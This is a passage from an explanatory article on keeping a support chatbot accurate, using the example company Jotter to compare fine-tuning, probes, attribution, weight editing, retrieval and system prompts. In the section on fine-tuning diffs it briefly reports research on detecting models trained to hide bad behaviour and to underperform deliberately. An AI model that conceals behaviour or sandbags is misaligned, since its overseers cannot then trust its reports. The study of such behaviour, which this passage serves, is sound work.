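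The result also applies only to questions like the ones in the test. Questions written from the documentation don't test what the model says about the Excel export. A random sample of real customer messages is better because it includes undocumented features about as often as customers ask about them, though someone then has to work out the right answers. Even this sample goes out of date, because once the offline mode is removed, customers will start asking why.

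The sixth premise is largely sound for the 400 documented facts, because Jotter knows the right answers and can test which facts the model states reliably. Jotter can't test every question about everything else. It also can't prove that the model has lost a withdrawn fact, only that the model rarely gives the old answer to the questions Jotter tried.

### Training a probe

Another approach is to look inside the model. For every token it processes, a language model computes long lists of numbers called *activations*. A *probe* is a small program that predicts something from these numbers, such as whether the model is about to give a wrong answer. A probe could be useful for live questions, because it can make this prediction without being given the right answer.

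In May 2025, Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025), in *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, tested whether a probe can detect that a model is able to recall a particular fact. Their procedure shows how people usually train one:

1. They collected facts about football players, films, cities and songs, and turned them into unfinished sentences such as "The director of the movie Inception is".
2. They labelled a fact "known" if more of the right answer's tokens were among the model's 500 likeliest next tokens than among the least likely 30% of its vocabulary, and "forgotten" if the reverse was true.
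3. They recorded the activations, x, at the last token of each unfinished sentence.
4. They trained the probe on 70% of the facts and tested it on the rest.

The probe computes

p(known) = σ(w · x + b)

Here w contains one weight for each number in x, b is a constant added to the weighted sum, and σ converts the total into a probability. The probe is called linear because it only multiplies the activations by weights and adds up the results. Training adjusts w and b to lower the usual penalty for giving the correct label a low probability, and leaves the language model unchanged.

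The probe labelled 82% of the test facts correctly on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, compared with 51% for a baseline that ignored the activations. A probe on another model, Pythia 12B, reached 79%, but the baseline there was already 67%, so the probe improved on it by much less.

Tamoyan and colleagues then changed the text around the test sentences without retraining the probe.

| Change to the test sentence | Probe accuracy |
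|---|---|
| None | 82.0% |
| Single quotation marks around the name | 80.2% |
| An unrelated sentence first | 79.1% |
| The same fact as a question first | 75.6% |
| Facts about other names first | 75.3% |
| Other facts about the same name first | 65.0% |

The last row is the most worrying for a support chatbot, because everything in a conversation with Jotter's chatbot is about Jotter.

Even at 82% accuracy, the probe would raise many false alarms. Suppose the model has learned 360 of the 400 product facts, and the probe is equally accurate on learned and missing ones. It would flag about 33 of the 40 missing facts, along with about 65 that the model has learned. The labels also count a fact as learned if the right answer is among the 500 most likely tokens, even when the model gives a different answer. For documented facts, Jotter would do better to ask the model the questions and check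 its answers.

A probe probably can't detect an outdated fact either. If the model learned about the offline mode in March and the company withdrew it in May, the weights don't reflect the withdrawal, so the old fact should look as well known as any other.

### When a familiar name leads to an invention

A model can recognize a name without having learned the fact in question. Tamoyan and colleagues tested Gemma 2 2B on 3,669 names, and 1,865 were neither completely known nor completely forgotten. Earlier work on the same family of models suggests why such cases are dangerous.

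Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for internal signals that separate familiar names from unfamiliar ones. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many components, only a few of which are active at once. One component responded to names the model could recall facts about, such as the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and another to unfamiliar names, such as the invented "Turquoise Submarine". Both components did this for songs, films, cities and basketball players.

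The researchers then changed the strength of these signals while the chat model Gemma 2 2B responded to questions about unfamiliar names. Strengthening the unfamiliar-name signal made the model decline to answer almost every time, and removing it made the model decline much less often. Strengthening the familiar-name signal made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent basketball player it had previously declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in two larger models.

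Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) reports a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A group of "can't answer" signals appears to be active by default when the model replies to a user, and signals for familiar names and known answers suppress it. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answers "Basketball". When asked about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, the model apologises because nothing suppresses the default signals.

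The mechanism can fail. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. The familiar-name signals were weakly active and held back the "can't answer" signals, although the model had no paper of his to name. Once it had started to answer, it produced a plausible guess. When the researchers suppressed the familiar-name signals strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

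This is only part of the explanation, because strengthening the unfamiliar-name signals did not make the model decline the question about Michael Jordan. Lindsey and colleagues also estimate that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the examples they published are the successes.

If the same mechanism operates in Jotter's chatbot, fine-tuning could make inventions more likely. Before training, "Jotter" is an unfamiliar name, and the model may respond that it can't answer. After training on thousands of texts about Jotter, the name is very familiar, which could suppress the "can't answer" signals for the Excel question as well as the PDF question. That would fit the loss of caution described in *SEAT*, though nobody has tested this explanation on a product. Monitoring the familiar-name signal would not help much, because it would probably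 be active in every conversation.

### Tracing a wrong answer to its source

*Training-data attribution* tries to identify the training texts that most influenced an answer. In its most direct form, it removes one text, trains the model again and measures the difference:

influence of text i = log p(answer, trained on all texts) − log p(answer, trained without text i)

If Jotter's 3.5 million words of training data consist of 7,000 texts of 500 words each, this requires 7,000 more training runs. At about $7 each, the runs would cost $49,000, and the company would have to repeat them after every update. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) call this approach prohibitively expensive in *DATE-LM*, a benchmark for attribution methods, and note that even an approximate version takes hundreds of training runs.

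The result could also mislead. If 50 texts mention the offline mode, removing any one of them barely changes the answer, so each appears to have almost no influence.

Practical methods estimate the influence without retraining. Training on a text moves the weights in a certain direction. One simple method calculates that direction for each text and the direction that would make the chatbot's answer more probable, then scores the text by how well the two match. *dattri-LLM* (2026), which presents software for such methods, compares their scores with the results of retraining on models of up to seven billion weights. With one method, a more detailed calculation brought the scores closer to the retraining results but took much longer.

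Jiao and colleagues tested attribution methods for choosing training data, finding toxic examples and tracing facts. No method was best at all three, and in some applications simpler tools that don't attempt attribution were as good or better.

Jotter could start by searching its training texts for "offline". If it has recorded which help page each generated text came from, it can also trace the matches back to those pages. This takes little effort and will often be enough when the fact is in the training data. The company can see what to correct, although the search doesn't prove that a particular text caused the answer.

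The false answer about Excel export is harder to trace because no training text mentions it. An attribution method would still give every text a score, and the texts about PDF export might well rank highest. Those texts are already accurate, so the company would have no errors in them to correct. The false answer may come more from the base model's original training data, which the company usually doesn't have.

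### How deeply a model absorbs a new fact

A model may repeat a fact when asked directly but fail to use it everywhere else. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) introduces tests for *belief depth*, the degree to which a newly added fact behaves like one the model learned in its original training.

They used 24 false facts, so that the new information would usually compete with what the model had learned before. The facts ranged from plausible news events to the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. The researchers gave each fact to Llama 3.3 70B in three ways:

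- **Prompting.** Another model wrote 20 persuasive system prompts, and the researchers used the most effective one.
- **Direct editing.** A method called AlphaEdit changed selected weights to replace one answer with another.
- **Synthetic documents.** They fine-tuned the model with LoRA on 40,000 generated documents consistent with the fact, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web texts.

The first test was *generality*, or whether the model used the fact when the question didn't mention it. One false fact was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers asked for code for a smart oven, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Prompted models and models trained on synthetic documents used the new facts widely, but edited models mostly did not.

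The second test was *robustness*. The researchers told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. They also asked it to find the error in a text containing the false fact, and had another model argue against the fact for four turns. Prompted models often abandoned the fact. Models trained on synthetic documents mostly kept it, and often tried to persuade their opponent. When the researchers repeated the training on Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, longer reasoning made almost no difference. The most absurd facts were less robust.

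In the third test, the researchers trained probes on the model's internal representations to separate true statements from false ones, then applied them to the new facts. After the model was prompted or trained on synthetic documents, the probes usually classified the false fact as true and the real one as false.

In a stricter test, the researchers taught a smaller model 20 false and 20 true facts and included 20 more that it had not been taught. They trained probes on 59 of the 60 subjects and checked whether the probes could classify the remaining one. The probes caught most of the false facts. Among those taught with synthetic documents, they missed all the invented events dated after the model's training data ended and three of the five dated shortly before. Slocum and colleagues caution that a probe may partly detect the style of the generated documents, so catching a fact doesn't prove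 that the model treats it as false.

In a summary for Anthropic's alignment blog, Slocum and colleagues call synthetic documents a partial success at changing what a model treats as true. For Jotter, the result is more encouraging, because product facts are usually plausible and don't contradict basic knowledge of the world. The result supports the second premise, that a model can learn to use new facts in situations the training texts never described.

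The same result is a problem for the sixth premise. The better the training works, the more a new fact resembles everything else the model has learned, and the harder it is to find by examining the model's internals. A well-taught fact could also be harder to withdraw. A company that lists recent changes in the system prompt needs the prompt to override what the model learned, and in this experiment prompts usually failed to do that. The evidence is only indirect, because those prompts urged the model to doubt the fact and did not announce that a product had changed.

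Prompted facts were shallow by comparison, but this can be an advantage for a company, because deleting a line from the prompt removes the fact unless it is also in the model's weights.

### What the tests can miss

A model that is only following an instruction can look as if it has learned a fact. The prompted models passed the generality tests and the ordinary probes, yet often dropped the fact when challenged. Jotter should therefore test its fine-tuned model without the documentation or any list of changes in the prompt. Otherwise it won't know whether the fine-tuning or the prompt produced the right answers.

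One model's answers also depended on the form of the question. After training on the false law of gravity, it used the law to solve physics problems but could identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text. A Jotter chatbot might similarly answer "no" when asked whether the app has an offline mode, then recommend that mode to someone packing for a flight. Tests therefore need to include tasks as well as direct questions.

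When grading answers, Slocum and colleagues left out those too ambiguous to classify, which is reasonable for comparing two versions of a fact. In a support chat, however, an ambiguous answer about a refund is a failure, so Jotter should count it as one.

New facts can also affect answers on other subjects. The false law of gravity changed a model's estimates of the chances of finding planets around other stars, as it should in a consistent model. But Slocum and colleagues found that models brought up the new fact in unrelated conversations unless the training included ordinary web text and a special marker at the start of each synthetic document. After training its chatbot on the fact that the offline mode is gone, Jotter should therefore check related answers, such as what happens to unsynced notes, and answers that should stay the same, such as whether Evernote works offline.

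### Changing one fact directly in the weights

If a company could change one fact in the weights and leave the rest alone, maintaining a fine-tuned model would be much more like correcting a document. This is the aim of AlphaEdit and similar methods. They treat a matrix W in the model as a memory that receives a representation k of a subject, such as "Jotter's export limit", and returns an output that leads to the answer. The method looks for a change Δ that satisfies two conditions:

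(W + Δ)k = v, for the fact to be changed

(W + Δ)kᵢ = Wkᵢ, for the facts to be kept

Here v is an output that leads to the new answer. The second condition means that the edit does not affect other facts. AlphaEdit enforces this condition, at least approximately, for a large sample of those facts.

In Slocum and colleagues' tests, editing did poorly throughout. It often added one aspect or consequence of a fact without making the rest consistent with it. For example, the model might give the new oven temperature in answer to one question but still write recipes with the old one.

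The comparison put AlphaEdit at some disadvantage because each fact was a description several paragraphs long, which the researchers had to break into single-sentence edits. Changing Jotter's export limit from 20 notes to 50 is closer to what the method is designed for. But customers also ask how many exports they need for 120 notes, and an edit that changes only the stated limit would leave that answer wrong. Withdrawing the offline mode affects even more answers. The company would have to run the same tests after an edit as after another round of training.

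### Reading out what fine-tuning changed

Some newer methods compare a fine-tuned model with its base model and try to describe the difference in words. They don't need the training texts, so they can help someone inspecting a model trained by another company.

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran a model before and after fine-tuning on the first few words of random web pages and averaged the differences in activations. They then translated the average into words. A model trained on false facts about baking produced words such as "Culinary", although the web pages had nothing to do with food.

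An AI agent that received these readouts identified the general subject of the training for 91% of 33 models. It scored at least 4 out of 5, which usually required specific details, for only 30%. Without the readouts, the best agent identified the general subject for 39% and scored at least 4 for 1%, even with ten times as many questions to the models.

The trace faded when the researchers mixed unrelated text into the training data. When there was as much unrelated text as fine-tuning text, the agents could no longer reliably identify even the subject of the fine-tuning. This is awkward because mixing in other text is also one of the main ways to protect a model's existing skills.

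Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, found a method that copes better with mixed data and needs only the models' output scores. For each token v that could come next in a random text, they compute

difference(v) = score in the fine-tuned model − score in the base model

They then count which tokens most often have the largest increases. This method found more relevant words than the activation method at every mixture they tried, including one with twice as much unrelated text as training text. It could also separate subjects. For a model trained on baking and computer code, it produced one group of words about cakes and another about scripts. A further group was almost entirely fragments in capital letters from the headings of the training documents.

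Jotter could use this to catch accidents in its training data. If leftover menu text from its website had dominated the generated exercises, the menu words might appear near the top of the list. But words such as "export" and "notebook" only show that the model was trained on a note-taking app, which the company already knows. It needs to know whether the model learned a limit of 20 notes or 30, and the list doesn't contain that information.

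A more ambitious approach trains models to describe how fine-tuning has changed them. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned thousands of copies of a model, each on stories about one invented news event. They trained one LoRA that, when added to any of these copies, made it state the headline behind its stories. On 100 new copies, the stated headlines scored 4.2 out of 5 for similarity to the originals when using one base model and 4.6 when using another. But a LoRA trained to report hidden topics scored close to the minimum of 1 on the news task, so the method barely carried over from one kind of change to another.

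In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) got such reports to carry over much better by using a larger model and more varied examples. They tested their method on 56 models that other researchers had trained to behave badly and to hide it. An agent with their tool identified the hidden behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next best tool. The reports can still be false. In a test for deliberate underperformance, 15.8% of responses from comparable models without this behaviour claimed something like it.

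These tools are improving quickly. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, November 2026) improved some of them, but every method it tested still failed in some cases. None of the tools can yet list 400 product facts and mark the wrong ones. Most also need access to the model's weights or activations, so a company can't use them if it rents its model through a service that returns only text.

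### What a citation can show

A chatbot that answers from supplied documentation is easier to check, but not completely transparent. It can link to the help page on exporting, which gives the limit as 20, and still answer 30. A person can catch this by comparing the answer with the page. An answer that matches the page but wasn't based on it is harder to catch, because the citation shows only which passage the software supplied. A fine-tuned model might have produced 20 from its weights, and would then keep giving that limit after somebody changed the page to 50.

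*Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) tries to detect whether an answer draws on the supplied text or on the model's memory. A company can also test this without looking inside the model, by giving a test copy of the chatbot an export page with the limit changed from 20 to 35 and asking the usual questions. If the chatbot still answers 20, it isn't using the page. If it answers 35, the page determined that answer, though the model may still rely on memory when a customer asks something else.

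## Supplying the documentation when the question is asked

Jotter can also leave the model's weights unchanged and put its documentation in the model's input whenever a customer asks a question. The model then has the sentence "Jotter exports notes to PDF" available while it writes its answer. The company still has to decide how much of the documentation to include and how to find the right part. It also has to tell the model what the chatbot itself can do, which the help pages don't cover.

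### How retrieval works

*Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairly typical system for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the usual technical name for answering with retrieved text. Of its five steps, the software does the first two in advance and the other three for each question.

1. **Splitting.** The software cuts the documents into passages. Yang and colleagues use passages of 1,000 tokens that overlap by 300, so that a cut in the middle of an explanation does less harm. Jotter's documentation is short, and passages of five facts each would give it about 80.
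2. **Indexing.** A separate model, called an embedding model, converts each passage into a *vector*, a long list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar vectors.
3. **Searching.** The embedding model converts the question into a vector too, and the software compares it with the vector of every passage. Yang and colleagues keep the 20 closest.
4. **Ranking.** Another model looks at the question together with each of the 20 passages and scores how well they match. This is slower than comparing vectors, so the software does it only for the passages that the search has found. The best four go on to the next step.
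5. **Answering.** The software places the four passages before the question and instructs the language model to answer from them alone.

If q is the question's vector and d a passage's vector, both scaled to length 1, the search score is

similarity = q · d = Σ qᵢdᵢ

The score is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common.

An older method searches for the words themselves. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (Guruprakash and Krithika, 2026) explains that a system can use word search, vectors or both. Word search is good at finding exact names, such as Evernote's ENEX format. Vectors are better when the customer and the manual use different words, as when someone asks about a plane and the help page says "offline".

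### The Excel question, step by step

The customer asks, "Can I export my notes to Excel?" No Jotter passage contains the word "Excel", so a word search finds only passages that match the other words, such as "export" and "notes". A vector search always returns something, because some passage has to be the closest. Suppose it gives the model four passages, with scores of 0.81 for PDF export, 0.64 for the Share menu, 0.60 for importing notes and 0.42 for storage limits.

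The company could discard passages that score below, say, 0.7. That would remove three of the four and keep the one on PDF export, which is the most likely to mislead. It scores high because it is about exporting notes, whether or not it answers the question.

The model now has an accurate description of how to export a note, which is to open it, choose Share, then Export. It might reply that the documentation mentions only PDF. Or it might repeat the steps and add "then select Excel". The second reply is more convincing than anything the model could have invented without the documentation, because a customer who follows the steps will find that the menu is real, though it has no Excel option.

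Abstention is therefore still necessary with retrieval, but it is easier. The model's input includes text that mentions PDF but not Excel, and a person or a program can check the answer against that text afterwards. However, the four retrieved passages can't show whether any of the other 76 mention Excel.

Of the example's other questions, the PDF one is easy because the right passage uses the customer's own words. Answering "Does it work on a plane?" depends on whether the search connects planes with offline use. Once Jotter withdraws the offline mode, somebody should replace its page with one stating that the mode is gone, because if the page is just deleted, the search will return the next closest match. "Could you email me these instructions?" might bring up a page on sharing notes by email, which could lead the chatbot to promise an email it can't send.

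### Putting the whole manual in the input

A company with a short manual can skip the search and give the model the whole manual. Jotter's 10,000 words come to roughly 13,400 tokens. Guruprakash and Krithika report that Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, could already take up to a million tokens, about 75 times that amount.

Sending the entire manual removes one source of error, because the software can't miss a relevant passage. It also lets the model correctly state that the documentation doesn't mention an Excel export. The model still can't infer that Jotter lacks one, unless the manual includes a list of formats described as complete.

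Supplying the whole manual takes more computation and can distract the model. The manual is about 20 times as long as four passages of about 170 tokens each. If customers ask 1,000 questions a day, the model has to process 13.4 million tokens of documentation instead of about 0.7 million. In a standard language model, the work of relating tokens to one another also grows with the square of the input's length. Software can reduce the computation by saving and reusing the calculations for the manual, which stays the same for every question.

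As for distraction, *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* gave small models between one and five retrieved passages and found that more was not reliably better. On anatomy questions, Mistral 7B, an open-weight model, scored 61.5% with one passage, 68.1% with two and 62.2% with five. No number of passages was best for every model and subject, and the gap between the best and worst number could be large. The models date from 2023, and current ones are probably much better at ignoring irrelevant text, but a company should test this on its own questions before giving a model all its documentation.

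For Jotter, sending the whole manual is the sensible place to start. A company with tens of thousands of help pages needs to search them instead. It can keep some of the benefit of sending everything by including a complete list of features, one line each, with every question and retrieving only the details. The prompt then lists every feature even when the search returns the wrong page.

### Stating what the chatbot can do

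The system prompt is the natural place for facts about the chatbot itself. Jotter's could read:

> You answer questions on Jotter's website. You have no tools. You cannot send email, open a customer's account, contact staff or do anything after you finish your reply. If a customer asks for one of these things, say that you can't do it and give the support team's address. Use only the documentation below for facts about Jotter. If it doesn't mention a feature, say so and don't describe steps for using it.

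The career counselor's prompt gave the chatbot a role but left out the fact that it couldn't search job postings. The list of limits includes facts of that kind. The instruction about undocumented features marks where the product facts end, which a model's weights can't do. A company can also add a few plain statements of what the product doesn't do. If the prompt includes "PDF is the only export format," the chatbot has a written answer to the Excel question and doesn't have to infer one from a missing feature, though someone has to update that sentence when the product changes.

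Such a prompt reduces false claims but doesn't eliminate them, as Tang and colleagues found with small models. The prompt also has to match the deployment. If Jotter later gives its chatbot an email tool and nobody edits the prompt, the chatbot may refuse to do something it can do.

It is safer for software to write the list of tools. The program that runs the chatbot already has a record of which tools are connected, so it can generate "You have no tools" or "You can send email" at the start of each conversation. A person then has to write only the limits that don't depend on the tools.

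### How Anthropic and OpenAI handle it

Anthropic faces Jotter's problem with its chatbot, and its solution is unusually visible because it publishes the system prompts of its chat products. As of April, it was the only major AI company that did so, according to *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (Willison, 2026).

Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), a German page, reproduces the model's September 1, 2026 prompt in English. The prompt lists Anthropic's current models and products, followed by the words "Claude's product knowledge ends here" and a note that Claude has no access to the documentation and that details may have changed. If someone asks about prices, message limits or how to do something in the app, Claude should say it doesn't know and direct the person to the support site. A later paragraph does name some features that users can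 turn on and off, such as web search.

This instruction to abstain is very cautious. Claude has to turn away even easy questions about the app, and Jotter could hardly run a support chatbot that way. But the published text covers only some of Claude's conversations. According to *System prompts*, the page that introduces the collection, Anthropic publishes one version for each current model, used in some chats with web search turned off. It doesn't publish the versions used with search on.

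*Claude Opus 4.7*, a third-party page that tracks changes in Claude's prompts, quotes an earlier prompt that tells Claude to search Anthropic's documentation before answering questions about the company's products. This suggests that Claude can look up the answer when it has search, whereas it is told to admit that it doesn't know when it has no search. Neither instruction relies on what the model learned about the products in training.

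Anthropic trains Claude and writes its documentation, so it is in a better position than almost anyone to teach Claude about itself. Its choice is therefore some evidence against the stronger form of the case for fine-tuning, which holds that the company can leave the documentation out of the input. Anthropic may also train Claude on product facts, so the choice doesn't prove that such training fails. Timing alone could also explain the choice. According to the prompt, Fable 5.1's reliable knowledge ends in June 2026, more than two months before the prompt's date, and products can change in between.

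The prompts also address the opposite error, in which a chatbot denies a capability it has. Willison quotes a new instruction in the Opus 4.7 prompt for Claude to search for a suitable tool before concluding that it lacks access to something, such as a person's calendar or location. Claude can have tools that are not described in its input at the start of the conversation. Willison also notes that the published prompts leave out the tool descriptions, which he considers arguably more important than the prompts. When he asked Claude for them, it listed 23 tools, including ones for weather and sports data.

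None of this helps a company that builds a chatbot on Claude through Anthropic's programming interface. The published prompts apply only to Anthropic's own apps, so Jotter would have to write its own prompt.

OpenAI addresses the problem in its Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave. The October 2025 version says the assistant should be forthright about its "knowledge, confidence, capabilities, and actions" (OpenAI, 2025). An operator can override this rule only with an explicit instruction. By that standard, telling a model that it is a water park assistant doesn't permit it to pretend that it can summon security. The February 2025 version says that facts about tools belong in a message from OpenAI or the operator that lists and documents the tools. It also says the assistant should be explicit when it can't carry out an instruction.

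The Model Spec describes OpenAI's aims, which its models don't always meet. But the same division between training and input is sensible for Jotter too. Training can teach the chatbot a general habit of being honest about its abilities, while the input lists the abilities it currently has.

### Retrieval compared with training on the same facts

The early comparison in *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* used 910 multiple-choice questions about events in the United States between August and November 2023, after the models' training data ended. GPT-4 wrote the questions from Wikipedia passages, and the researchers checked them by hand. They gave three small models the same passages through retrieval or continued pretraining. In one version of the training, they added ten paraphrases of each passage.

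The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Guessing would score 25%.

| Model | No help | Retrieval | Trained on passages | Trained on paraphrases | Trained on paraphrases, plus retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 48.1 | 87.5 | 50.4 | 58.8 | 83.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 35.3 | 58.5 | 21.9 | 39.2 | 52.0 |
| Orca 2 7B | 45.6 | 87.6 | 51.1 | 56.6 | 82.6 |

For every model, retrieval was far more accurate than fine-tuning, even when the training data included ten paraphrases. Accuracy after fine-tuning kept rising as the researchers added paraphrases. Adding retrieval to a fine-tuned model gave a worse result than using retrieval with the original model. A company that already supplies its documentation with each question could therefore make its chatbot worse by also training it on that documentation in this way.

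The test suited retrieval because every question came from one passage in the store. The training method was also the weakest available. It used plain text, at most ten rewordings and no more than five passes. Later methods such as Active Reading get much more out of training.

The researchers also tested five academic subjects covered in the models' original training. Retrieval beat fine-tuning in 28 of 30 comparisons, though often by only a few points. Both exceptions involved Llama 2 7B, in astronomy and college chemistry.

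A more recent study by Yang and colleagues seems at first to reverse the result. They tested three models, each with about seven billion weights, on more than 10,000 multiple-choice questions they had written about events of 2024. The questions were intended to require combining several pieces of information, and guessing would again score 25%.

| Model | No help | Continued pretraining | Retrieval | Supervised fine-tuning |
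|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 27.6 | 32.0 | 65.4 | 81.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 27.8 | 32.9 | 67.2 | 83.2 |
| Llama 2 7B Instruct | 32.6 | 39.2 | 75.3 | 88.4 |

Continued pretraining again did little, and retrieval more than doubled every score. But supervised fine-tuning beat retrieval by 13 to 16 points. A supporter of fine-tuning could reasonably cite this as evidence that a company should turn its documentation into questions and train on them.

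### What the 81 to 88% measured

The fine-tuned models in Yang and colleagues' study picked from four multiple-choice options instead of writing answers. The researchers added a *classification head*, a small layer that scores each option, and trained the models to score the correct one highest. This layer can't produce the written answer a customer would need, such as instructions for exporting a note.

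The training questions also came from the same events as the test questions. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 each wrote two questions for every passage of about 200 tokens. The models were trained on DeepSeek-R1's questions and tested on GPT-4's. A 200-token passage contains a limited number of facts, so many test questions probably covered the same facts as the training questions. This is a fair test of whether a model can handle a reworded question, but it provides little evidence about how the model would handle questions that nobody anticipated.

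The models may also have learned to pick the right answer from patterns in how the questions are written. When a language model writes a multiple-choice question, the right option might tend to be longer or more specific than the wrong ones. Yang and colleagues acknowledge in general terms that supervised fine-tuning can mix learning facts with learning the patterns of a task.

This explanation is more likely because the researchers used LoRA only on parts of the attention layers in both kinds of training. Kaplan and colleagues found that a small model learned just 1% of new facts when they trained only its attention layers. If the same is true here, it would explain why continued pretraining did so badly, and would also raise the question of how supervised fine-tuning could have taught the models so many facts. The two studies used different models and tasks, so this is only a reason for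 suspicion.

Multiple choice has another limitation. The model must pick an option, so it can't abstain, and it gets some questions right by luck. Suppose it knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses at random on the rest. Then

accuracy = k + (1 − k) × 0.25

Mistral's score of 32.0% after continued pretraining corresponds to answering only about 9% of the questions without guessing. Its 65.4% with retrieval corresponds to 54%, and its 81.3% after supervised fine-tuning to 75%. The test can't show whether, in a support chat, the fine-tuned model would invent answers to the other 25% or admit that it doesn't know.

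It also can't show what happens with the Excel question, because every question had a correct option. A better test would be to train a model on a product's documentation, give the same documentation as input to an identical model without that training, and ask both for written answers about real and missing features. Existing comparisons that use written answers are closer to this test, and they mostly favour supplying the text. In Hou and colleagues' tests, for example, retrieval beat the best training method on single facts, both new and replaced, though training did better at combining replaced facts.

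### Where grounded answers go wrong

Guruprakash and Krithika write that retrieval "shifts the reliability problem from the model to the retriever". They warn that if the search returns the wrong passage, the model will faithfully quote it. This describes some errors well, but others occur even when the search works perfectly.

**The search misses the passage.** Jotter still has its offline mode and a page about it, but when a customer writes "I'm flying tomorrow, can I still edit my notes?", the search returns four passages about editing and none about offline mode. The company can retrieve more passages, combine keyword search with vector search, or rewrite the page to include the words customers use.

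**The passage is out of date.** Jotter has withdrawn the mode, but an old announcement of it is still in the store. The search retrieves the announcement and the model reports it accurately, so comparing the answer with the passage won't reveal the error. Only someone who knows the product can catch it, and deleting the announcement fixes it.

**The model overrides the passage.** The page gives a limit of 20 notes, but the model answers with a different number it learned in training. This is more likely for well-known subjects, as Crespin and colleagues found with replaced facts. The risk is therefore greater for a company like Cursor, whose product appears all over the web, than for Jotter.

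Hou and colleagues' results help to separate cases where the model overrides the document from cases where the search misses the right passage. The old fact came up for 2.5% of questions when the model had the right document and for 8.9% when it depended on a search. The additional 6.4 points probably come mostly from missed passages.

**The passage doesn't contain the answer.** This happens with the Excel question. Improving the search can't help, because the answer isn't in the store.

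*Sufficient Context* (2024) examines this last error by sorting questions according to whether the supplied text contains enough information to answer them. Every model tested often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining when the text was insufficient. The models were right more often with sufficient text, but when they failed, they still usually answered wrongly rather than abstaining. The smallest model, a 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma, had particular trouble avoiding wrong answers when the text was insufficient.

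The models could also answer a large share of the questions correctly without sufficient text, presumably because they had learned some of the answers in training. For general questions, requiring a model to abstain whenever the text is insufficient would therefore lose correct answers. The decision is easier for Jotter because its base model learned almost nothing about Jotter in training, so an answer that goes beyond the supplied text is probably a guess.

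### Adding up the errors

A short calculation shows which errors matter most. Let r be the share of questions for which the model receives the right passage. Let e₁ be the rate at which it invents something when it has that passage, and e₂ the rate when it doesn't. Then

inventions = r × e₁ + (1 − r) × e₂

Suppose, for illustration, that the software finds the right passage 90% of the time, and that the model invents something in 2% of its answers when it has the passage and 40% when it doesn't.

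0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.018 + 0.040 = 0.058

So 5.8% of answers contain an invented feature or capability. The search fails to find the relevant passage for only one question in ten, but those questions account for more than two thirds of the answers with inventions.

The formula assumes that a right passage exists. For questions about undocumented features, the invention rate is simply e₂. If these make up a share u of all questions, the total becomes

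inventions = (1 − u) × [r × e₁ + (1 − r) × e₂] + u × e₂

The table compares three improvements, first when the documentation covers every question and then when one question in ten is about something it doesn't mention.

| Change | All questions documented | One in ten undocumented |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8% | 9.2% |
| Halve inventions with the right passage (2% to 1%) | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| Halve missed passages (10% to 5%) | 3.9% | 7.5% |
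| Halve inventions without the passage (40% to 20%) | 3.8% | 5.4% |

A better search and a more cautious model help about equally when the documentation covers everything, but caution helps much more when the documentation has gaps, because it also helps with questions that no search can answer. A company that works only on search may therefore be disappointed, particularly if its customers often ask about features the product lacks.

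The same sum helps choose between a search and the whole manual. With the whole manual in the input, r is 1 for documented questions, so the invention rate is e₁. A longer input might raise e₁ above 2%, but the whole manual is still the better choice as long as e₁ stays below 5.8%.

### Measured error rates

The best-known test of commercial products that answer from retrieved text is *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), which covered legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. According to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026), Lexis+ AI hallucinated in 17% of cases and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research in 33%, compared with 43% for GPT-4 without the legal tools. Stanford HAI's summary of an earlier draft of *Hallucination-Free?* reports that a third tool, Ask Practical Law AI, was wrong more than 17% of the time.

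By these figures, the better product had about 60% fewer hallucinations than GPT-4 and the worse one only about 23% fewer. A company that plans to buy a retrieval system can therefore infer little about its error rate from the label "retrieval".

The percentages are a poor guide to Jotter's own rate. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) cautions that the study appears to have tested older versions of the products. Legal research is also much harder than product support. A law library holds a vast number of documents, many of them very similar, and old decisions stay in it after later courts overrule them. Jotter has 80 passages and can delete any that are no longer true.

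In *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval*, Haque, Mehdi and colleagues (2026) tested a more elaborate system built around Llama 3.1 8B. The model first answers from memory and rates its confidence. If the rating is too low, the software searches trusted sources and then the wider web, removes irrelevant documents and has the model write a new answer. The software then splits the answer into claims and checks each against the documents. If the support is too weak and no sources are left to try, the system returns an apology instead of an answer.

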